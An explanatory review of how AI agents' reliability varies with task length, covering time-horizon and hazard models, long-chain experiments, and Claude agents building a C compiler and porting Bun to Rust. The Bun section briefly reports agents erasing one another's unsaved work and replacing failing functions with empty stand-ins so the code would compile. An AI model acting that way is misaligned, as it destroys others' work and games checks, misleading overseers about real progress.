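A long task may be difficult because it is more likely to contain something very hard, not because small risks add up. Jacob Hilton developed this idea in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. Bradley–Terry scores are ratings like those used for chess players, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' scores. Here, the model's odds of success equal the ratio of its score to the task's.

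Hilton keeps the subtasks but lets only the hardest one decide the result. Imagine that a task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the model draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Among all n_M + n_T numbers, each is equally likely to be the largest, so

S = n_M/(n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to human time t, this becomes S = h/(h + t). An agent then succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon h, and on a fifth of tasks four times as long as the horizon. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of h, the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

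METR's formula has the same shape, with a slope b that METR fits to each model. In Hilton's account, the odds of success are h/t, so they halve with each doubling of human time, and b should be ln 2, or about 0.69. In METR's original results, the slope was 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 0.49 and 0.78 for the other AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average of roughly 0.6. Hilton expected slopes slightly below his prediction, because errors in the measured human times flatten the curve. The agreement is fairly good for an account that fixes the slope in advance, although a slope near 0.69 can also arise in other ways.

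On this account, a longer task can be harder without containing more decisions that the agent must get right one after another. A task might take a person four hours because one problem in it takes three and a half hours. The rest of the work could be trivial, so an agent that solves that problem has nearly finished.

Hilton and Ord agree that neither account is complete. Hilton notes that Ord's constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors, while his own leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied by suggesting a gauntlet, in which the agent must pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty. This is the same as Ord's model if the subtasks are all equally hard, and comes close to Hilton's if one is far harder than the rest. Hilton thinks the ideal model would combine more subtasks with harder ones, but that METR's data are too noisy to fit it.

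### A hazard that declines

Ord noticed from the start that people do not follow his formula. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he halved the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula predicts 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, and the gap between people and the formula is much larger than he reported.

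In February 2026 he changed his mind about agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who refitted METR's results with the Weibull distribution, the usual next step up in survival analysis. It has a second adjustable number, κ:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

When κ = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises as a task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With κ = 0.7, for example, the hazard falls by about a fifth each time the elapsed human time doubles.

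Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. Ord puts most agents around 0.6, with little change as models improved, and people at about 0.37. The gains over the years came almost entirely from changes in λ. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 in every case. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

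For the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. If a person with a κ of 0.37 and an agent with a κ of 0.6 have the same horizon, the person succeeds on 22% of tasks eight times as long as the horizon, and the agent on 9%. On tasks an eighth as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds 82% of the time and the person 73%.

The four formulas are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon:

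| | Success at h/2 | At 2h | At 4h | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 6% | 0.32h |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 65% | 32% | 16% | 0.20h |
| Hilton's h/(h + t) | 67% | 33% | 20% | 0.25h |
| METR's curve, b = 0.6 | 65% | 35% | 23% | 0.20h |

The constant hazard differs clearly from the other three, which stay within a few percentage points of each other up to twice the horizon. According to Ord, METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull. The choice matters far more for very reliable work, where Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curves put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's formula gives. That gap depends heavily on the fitted numbers, and with the values in the table it is only about twofold. METR has too few failures on very short tasks to settle which formula is right, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

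If the hazard declines within tasks, that may be because the important choices come early. In the invented parser job, the agent decided at its third step whether to build a shared reader, and no later step could do much damage. The hazard could also decline because an agent makes fewer mistakes once it has worked out how a program is organised. Before choosing between such explanations, we need to know whether the hazard declines within a task at all.

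### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

METR compares success on tasks that take people minutes with success on different tasks that take hours. It does not record when an agent fails within a long task. A fitted curve that flattens with length may therefore reflect differences between tasks rather than anything that happens during them.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours for an agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each task the hazard is constant. The agent then succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of tasks of about 2.4 hours, and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard with a half-life of 2.4 hours would predict only 10% at eight hours. Almost all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks, so beyond that point the success rate falls about as slowly as it does for easy tasks. Fitting a single Weibull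 curve to these results will therefore give a declining hazard, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

Ord anticipated this in a footnote to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, where he warns that averaging over tasks with different hazard rates would make the overall rate appear to decline, even if it were constant in every task. He doesn't return to the point in his later post.

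The overlap between the explanations can be exact. Give each task its own constant hazard λ, and let these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that most tasks are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous. The average success rate at length t is

∫₀^∞ h·e^(−λh) · e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t).

This is Hilton's formula, so an agent that faces a constant risk throughout every task can produce the same curve as an agent whose result depends only on the hardest subtask, and no number of additional tasks would tell them apart.

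Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. A hazard that rises within every task can also produce such a curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Zhao also shows that the κ fitted to a whole suite is only a lower limit on κ within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 rules out a hazard that declines more steeply than 0.6 implies, but is compatible with one that stays constant (κ = 1) or rises steadily (κ = 2). In a simulation with a constant hazard within each task, a Weibull fit to the suite gave κ = 0.53. Hamilton's numbers therefore describe METR's results fairly, but they are not evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

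There is still dispute over how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss based his claim about 80% horizons on this spread. In his model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on a 21-minute task of average difficulty for its length, but for a task picked at random the limit is 0.8 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR had estimated about 15 minutes. In the comments, METR staff replied that their curve already includes the spread, since they fit it to easy and hard tasks alike, and Moss withdrew his description of their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and his 80% horizons for recent AI systems were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. He had heard that, for some of the tasks with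 both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve leaves out. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard λ on a task of length t. It succeeds once with probability e^(−λt) and twice in a row with probability e^(−2λt), which is also its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long with the same hazard. Averaged over many tasks, the agent should therefore succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

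The multiplier is two only if the hazard is constant. For a Weibull hazard with shape k within a task, the multiplier is 2^(1/k). It is larger than two if the hazard declines (four when k = 0.5) and smaller if the hazard rises (1.4 when k = 2). If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, one success guarantees the next and the multiplier is one. Zhao used this relation to test METR's public data. He reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, but the relation takes a line or two to check.

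Runs launched together might fail together, because of a server fault, for instance, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. For GPT-5 on Time Horizon 1.0, the multiplier was about 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45. The intervals for all five of the strongest models on that suite lay below two. On Time Horizon 1.1, only five of the strongest models had enough runs from different batches, and the interval lay below two for three of them. A clearly declining hazard would require a model's whole interval to lie above two, and no model met that condition in any of his main analyses.

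This is shaky evidence that agents become more likely to fail as they go, which would reverse the February conclusion. When Zhao used only the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below two. His test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, that METR's formula describes the success curve, and that repeated runs of a task are independent. None of these assumptions can be verified from the data.

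A low multiplier could also arise even if the hazard doesn't change within a task. Tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, perhaps because they tend to contain ideas that it can't handle at all. This fits the many tasks on which an agent's runs all succeed or all fail. It would also mean that human hours understate how quickly difficulty grows for the agent.

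Zhao's proposed experiment would tell these explanations apart. Researchers would cut one task into nested pieces, such as its first 30 minutes, its first hour and the whole two hours, and run an agent many times on each. Because every piece starts the same way, differences between tasks could not be mistaken for a change in the hazard. Researchers could also insert an error at a chosen point and see how often the agent repairs it, which would estimate r directly. Another option is to use step-by-step records of where runs go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports from such records that the hazard accelerates, but its projections need caution because it gives 42% success over eight steps at 61% reliability per step, where simple multiplication gives 2%.

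Researchers who ran an experiment on nested pieces would still not know how many decisions the agents had to get right. If agents often failed in the second hour, the cause could be one decision that they often get wrong or fifty that they each get wrong only occasionally. Researchers can avoid that ambiguity by designing a task with a known number of equally hard steps, leaving only the error rate per step to measure.

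## A million simple moves: many steps and almost no choices

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how many easy steps a language model can take before it makes a mistake. They had models keep a running total of small numbers, which is about as easy as a long task can be.

### Adding up words

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values, added them to the running total and reported the result. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the task required, and the words served as the plan, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan, which Sinha and colleagues call execution.

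With one word per turn and no reasoning before answering, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to add a number to their own running total, and worse still when they also had to look the number up.

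Models could sum much longer lists of words when they reasoned before answering. Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and searched for the longest list a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer immediately, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could not get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones can probably go further.

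At ten seconds a word, a person would need six hours to add up by hand the longest list GPT-5 added up. GPT-5 did it in one agent step because the whole list arrived in one turn, and the task required no decisions. Numbers can be summed in any order, so the additions need not happen in sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix products, where order matters, and reasoning again made the runs substantially longer.

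They also use the constant-error formula to show how small gains in accuracy lengthen a run. A model that gets 98.9% of steps right has an even chance of completing 64 steps. At 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 128, and a further gain of less than 0.3 percentage points doubles the length again. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps doubling. A model's horizon can also double without the model learning to make any harder choice.

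### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes accuracy stays the same throughout a run, but in the experiment it fell. Two possible reasons are that the conversation gets longer and that it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

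When the earlier answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. The models, including the largest, became less accurate as the researchers inserted more errors into those answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, because a model trained to continue text with the most likely words tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

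This is strong evidence that errors cause further errors, because the researchers chose where to put the initial errors. In recordings of ordinary runs, an agent might make many mistakes simply because its task is hard, as Wang and colleagues warn in their review of such evidence. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also altered the earlier parts of long answers and found that adding errors hurt later accuracy more than removing them helped.

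However, the effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer. These models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones, and their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Many agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may matter less for them. Sinha and colleagues did find similar patterns when they looked at annotated failures of more realistic agents. The patterns appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

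An error can also persist without making the model any worse at the next step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, still adding one correctly at each step, so every later number was also wrong. When Serval put the correct number before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

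Numbering records is much easier than Sinha's task, which requires a look-up and an addition on every turn. That probably explains why Qwen3-8B made no mistakes until someone interfered. But it still needed accurate information about its position. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run.

### Can one number describe an agent's reliability?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal tries to summarise such failures with a single number, r, the agent's reliability per step, so that the agent completes H steps with probability r^H. Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared how well the results fitted r^H, a straight line, and a cliff, where the model is reliable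 up to some length and then fails. The formula r^H fitted best in 28 cases.

Reliability per step may not be constant, even though that assumption beat two alternatives. In Mittal's most agent-like task, a model must follow a hidden chain of nodes, and it can discover each node only by inspecting the one before it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with eight links. Constant reliability implies about 76% for chains with 16 links (0.87²), but the model succeeded on only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, while constant reliability implies 45%. Each percentage seems to come from only about 15 runs, but the gap for Qwen2.5-72B is hard to attribute to chance. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

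A single number can still be useful over the task lengths at which researchers have tested it. In *When Is Smaller Greener?*, Siraj and Barbati (2026) used it to predict the task length at which a larger model would start to need less energy per completed task than a smaller one. The smaller model uses less energy per step but has to start over more often. The researchers observed 88 of these switches among 15 models, and the predicted length fell within the observed range for 72 of them. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27-billion-parameter model. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter model.

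Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents fail faster than a constant rate predicts, based on 23,392 runs of ten models. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. But the average success rate across all ten models fell only from 76% to 51%, where the formula predicts about 34%. The longer tasks may differ from the short ones in more than the number of steps, so they are a poor test of whether r is constant.

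The newest models also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, as did Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness. Each stage is hard in itself, so these results don't measure how long the same models could keep a running total.

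Researchers also disagree about whether a shorter history helps. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, but Mittal found that success fell more steeply with the number of steps when the history was shortened. In Sinha's task, the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so older turns can only mislead it. Mittal suggests that the shortened history left out reasoning the model still relied on. If so, a shorter history helps only when it still contains the full current state of the task.

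### Twenty disks

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. When earlier researchers asked reasoning models to write out entire solutions, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but soon failed completely as the number of disks grew.

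In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead asked a model for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next request. The requests left out the rest of the history, so old mistakes could not accumulate in them, but a single wrong position would still have passed from one request to the next.

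To prevent this, Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had k more votes than any other. Suppose that each reply is correct with probability p and that all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong one wins, and the winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

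P = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The error rate in the experiment was roughly one in a thousand for replies of normal length. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long at the same risk. The lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves s, and the total cost grows as s × ln s. Voting on long stretches of moves would be far more expensive, because a long reply usually contains an error. At the same error rate per move, the formula implies that having the model produce 10,000 moves per reply would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

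Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. They threw away replies in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million replies.

Voting worked because the model seldom made the same mistake twice. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. The hardest move in the full run took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for that move, and in both the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one.

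Sinha and colleagues gained very little from voting on their running totals. Their samples all continued the same conversation, so they may have shared the same mistakes. The model could also rarely handle two words per turn without reasoning, and voting makes errors more likely when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### Did the prompt remove the hard part?

One could object that Meyerson and colleagues removed the hard part by telling the model how to solve the puzzle, and they largely agree. They distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution, and they tested only execution. Cognizant's own account of the experiment, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), similarly describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan".

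Giving the model the rule did not help it much, however. According to Meyerson and colleagues, language models suggest this rule most often when nobody gives them a strategy. The researchers contributed more by dividing the work into single moves and recognising that a model needs only the rule, the position and the previous move to make the next one. Finding such a division can be the hardest part of a real project.

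They also let the models divide up a problem themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system then solved the parts and recombined them. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. This partly answers the objection, but multiplication has a familiar method and a single correct answer, so the result doesn't show that agents can find a good way to divide up work that nobody has done before.

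It makes more sense to count the puzzle as one decision, the choice of the rule, and 1,048,575 opportunities for error, because once the model has the rule, there are no alternatives to choose between. Taken literally, though, the definition of a consequential decision would include every move, since one uncorrected error would have ruined the solution. An agent with a terminal could make every move with one short program, without reading any output along the way, so the puzzle's depth by Huang and colleagues' measure is one.

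Human time also measures the number of decisions better here than the number of steps does. METR times people who have computers, and a programmer could write the program in minutes, whereas moving the disks by hand at one move per second would take 291 hours. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, but they used it because it is a convenient test of long chains of model calls, which they wanted to study.

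### Which real work is like this?

Some office and programming work resembles the puzzle, such as converting records to a new format according to a written table, checking invoices against a price list, or renaming a function throughout a large program. A known rule determines each step, and the agent needs little information about earlier steps. The forty parsers are similar once the agent has decided to build a shared reader. Doing a thousand times as much of this work requires more computing and better error correction, but hardly any more judgement.

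Exact voting is less useful for most programming, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples added only 2 percentage points on short Python problems and half a point on a test of function calls. Programmers can run tests instead, which works well when a specification defines what the program must do, as in rewriting a compiler.

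Many projects combine a lot of routine work with a few hard choices. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that the text models write is similar, because only 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and it gives those tokens a separate error rate. The same idea can apply to an agent's steps. Suppose a task has 990 routine steps, which an agent gets right 99.99% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it gets right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is about 54%. Eliminating every error on the 990 routine steps would raise this to only 60%.

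Voting can also make an agent more likely to get a hard choice wrong. In the hypothetical database job, suppose the old address column has the more natural name, so the agent picks the right column only 40% of the time. If it answers repeatedly until one column is three votes ahead, its chance of choosing correctly falls to 23%. It would do better to search the website's code to find out which column is still in use.

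## Compilers and code ports: months of human work from a fixed specification

A good specification can settle most of the hard choices in a software project without making the project any smaller. In 2026 two Anthropic employees gave such projects to teams of Claude agents. One team wrote a compiler, and the other translated a large program from one programming language into another. Either project would have taken people many months, far longer than the time horizon METR had measured for any model at the time. Both employees were describing their own employer's product, so outside checks matter more than usual.

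### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) reports that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Carlini doesn't estimate how long the work would take a person, but Regehr (2026), who researches compiler testing, thinks that many programmers could not write such a capable compiler in six months.

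According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the database SQLite, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Its code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs exceeds 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so it calls GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, for that stage. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, because the agents' own versions still had bugs. He tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

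Much was settled before the agents started. C has a written standard, GCC shows what a correct compiler does with almost any program, and large test suites already existed. Carlini chose the goal, the language and a few design features, such as an internal representation that allows several rounds of optimisation. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback agents received, and added tests when he saw new kinds of mistake.

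The agents decided how to build everything else and which problem to work on next. No agent managed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and picked a different task if another agent had already claimed that one. Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, the main rival to GCC, examined the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler*. He found that the first major set of changes already contained the basic architecture, which closely follows textbook practice. So the agents made the largest design decision, but compiler engineers had agreed on a good answer decades earlier.

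Sixteen agents were useful as long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could work on a different one. When they started on the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug. However, Carlini came up with this method, and it depended on a finished compiler that already did the same job. Some pairs of files also failed together even though each worked on its own.

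### Outside tests of the compiler

Independent programmers confirmed much of this but also found large gaps. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler translated all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but the linker reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain why his kernel booted. The compiler's build of SQLite gave correct answers but ran 737 times slower than GCC's build without optimisation.

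Regehr's research group makes two tools that generate random C programs to test compilers. In an earlier trial, the new compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr cut each failing program he found down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex agent fix the compiler bugs. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more programs from each tool exposed no further mistranslations.

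Lattner had concluded from the code that the compiler would not work well much beyond its own tests. Regehr's result counts against the strongest version of this view, because a compiler written only to pass its tests could not have been repaired so easily. But Regehr's tools generate only valid programs in a subset of C. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a former compiler engineer reports that the compiler accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, and that it contains code for a common optimisation that had no effect on the output. Tests that run valid programs and check only their results would miss both faults.

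### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, its coding agent. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, which he created, from the language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files, and agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated it in 11 days in May. He used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and a fourth fixed them. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

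Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. Nobody has timed people doing this work, but the only figure METR could give for Claude Mythos Preview, a related model, was "at least 16 hours", and even a tenth of Sumner's estimate would far exceed that.

The old program determined nearly everything the new one should do. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions, and they make more than a million separate checks. Sumner decided what he calls the only two big questions. He had the agents translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and told them to keep the structure of the Zig code even where a Rust programmer would write something different.

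He then spent three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory in the program's data structures had to stay available, which Rust code often has to state and Zig code does not. Sumner read the results and tried the whole procedure on three files before starting on the rest.

After this preparation, agents could translate most files separately, but joining them was harder. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 units, but many parts of the old code depended on each other in circles. Agents decided where the tangled code should go and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 compiler errors that dozens of agents could work on at once. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they did so from midnight until 11:30 in the morning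 while the Bun team got some sleep.

Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a folder began to use commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved changes, and he had to forbid these commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, the agents began to replace functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler would have accepted. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Each correction took him little time but affected the work of dozens of agents.

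Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version was already in wide use. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test in which the old version leaked memory. The old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes in 4,096 rounds.

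### A hundred modules and three design choices

Both projects involved far more work than depth. Suppose a program consists of 100 modules, each of which takes a programmer eight hours. All the modules rely on three design choices: how modules exchange data, how they report errors, and which module frees memory that is no longer needed. Each choice takes a day and depends on the one before. Each module also contains one consequential decision of its own.

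The modules might be independent once the design is fixed, or each might build on the one before it:

| | Independent modules | Each builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for one person | 824 hours | 824 hours |
| Consequential decisions | 103 | 103 |
| Decision depth | 4 | 103 |
| Shortest time for a team of 100 | 4 days | 103 days |
| Work to redo if module 50 proves wrong at the end | 8 hours | up to 408 hours |

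Another hundred independent modules would add 800 hours of work but leave the depth at four. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 59% chance of success on one module and 2.5% on an 824-hour task. METR would not use the formula this way, since it intends the horizon to describe serial human labour, not a set of unrelated problems. But a program's modules are related, because they have to work together at the end.

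Splitting up the work doesn't make success more likely unless someone can check the parts, because all 103 decisions still have to be right. Shape of Code makes this point with the compiler's 351 files. If an agent gets each file right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁵¹, or 2.9%. At 90% per file, it is about one in ten million billion.

Now suppose that the agents write the compiler in 32 parts of 11 files and test each part separately. If each file has a 90% chance of being correct, a part has a 31% chance (0.9¹¹, which the post misprints as 3.1%). Getting a correct version of a part takes a little over three attempts on average, and thirteen attempts give a 99% chance of at least one. The agents would therefore need about 100 attempts at parts in total, instead of ten million billion attempts at the whole compiler.

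This calculation assumes that every part has a reliable test and that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. The second assumption is doubtful, because Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail. With a good test, people could still see which parts needed their help.

Module tests are less likely to catch mistakes in the three design choices, because a module can correctly implement a bad design. If an agent gets each of these choices right 90% of the time and nobody notices a mistake until the end, the project has at most a 73% chance of success, whether it has ten modules or a thousand. The agents rarely had to take this risk in the compiler and Bun projects. In Bun, Sumner made the two largest choices himself, and the old program had settled most of the others. For the compiler, textbooks describe a standard architecture.

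### Are long projects bundles of shorter ones?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half that. Cotra wrote in March on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, and had done better than "a naive reading" of their horizons would suggest. She thinks agents already seem to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

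Her explanation is that longer human work is easier to divide. Several people can hardly share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month's work usually divides into pieces that different people can do, and projects that take several person-years nearly always do. Cotra compares many of these projects to "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If this were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents handing out the work and others doing it.

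She doubts this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written tasks don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. We can learn little from the compiler and Bun about whether agents can divide a project this way, because much of the dividing had already been done. Compilers have standard stages, and Bun's programmers had spent years sorting its code into 1,448 files. Where the existing divisions weren't enough, as with the Linux kernel, a person found a new one.

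Cotra also reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may reflect a task's difficulty better than one person's working time. The two have been very similar for METR's tasks, which take up to perhaps 20 hours, but they could now diverge quickly. In the invented example, a team would finish the independent modules in four days and one person would need more than 20 weeks, but both would take about the same time on the chain of modules. So team time follows depth much more closely than solo time does. However, team time would be very expensive to measure. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year does not measure it, because a larger team might have finished sooner.

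### Faults that the tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old Bun and failed in the new one. His team has since fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked the program's state also added a file to a list that Bun uses to update web pages during development. Rust removes this kind of check from the released version of a program, so the released version no longer added the file, while the debugging version worked correctly.

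Another regression began when an agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of a number that had been about 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Nobody would have listed the value among the project's important decisions beforehand. A count of consequential decisions based on the test suite would also have left it out, because every test passed with the wrong value.

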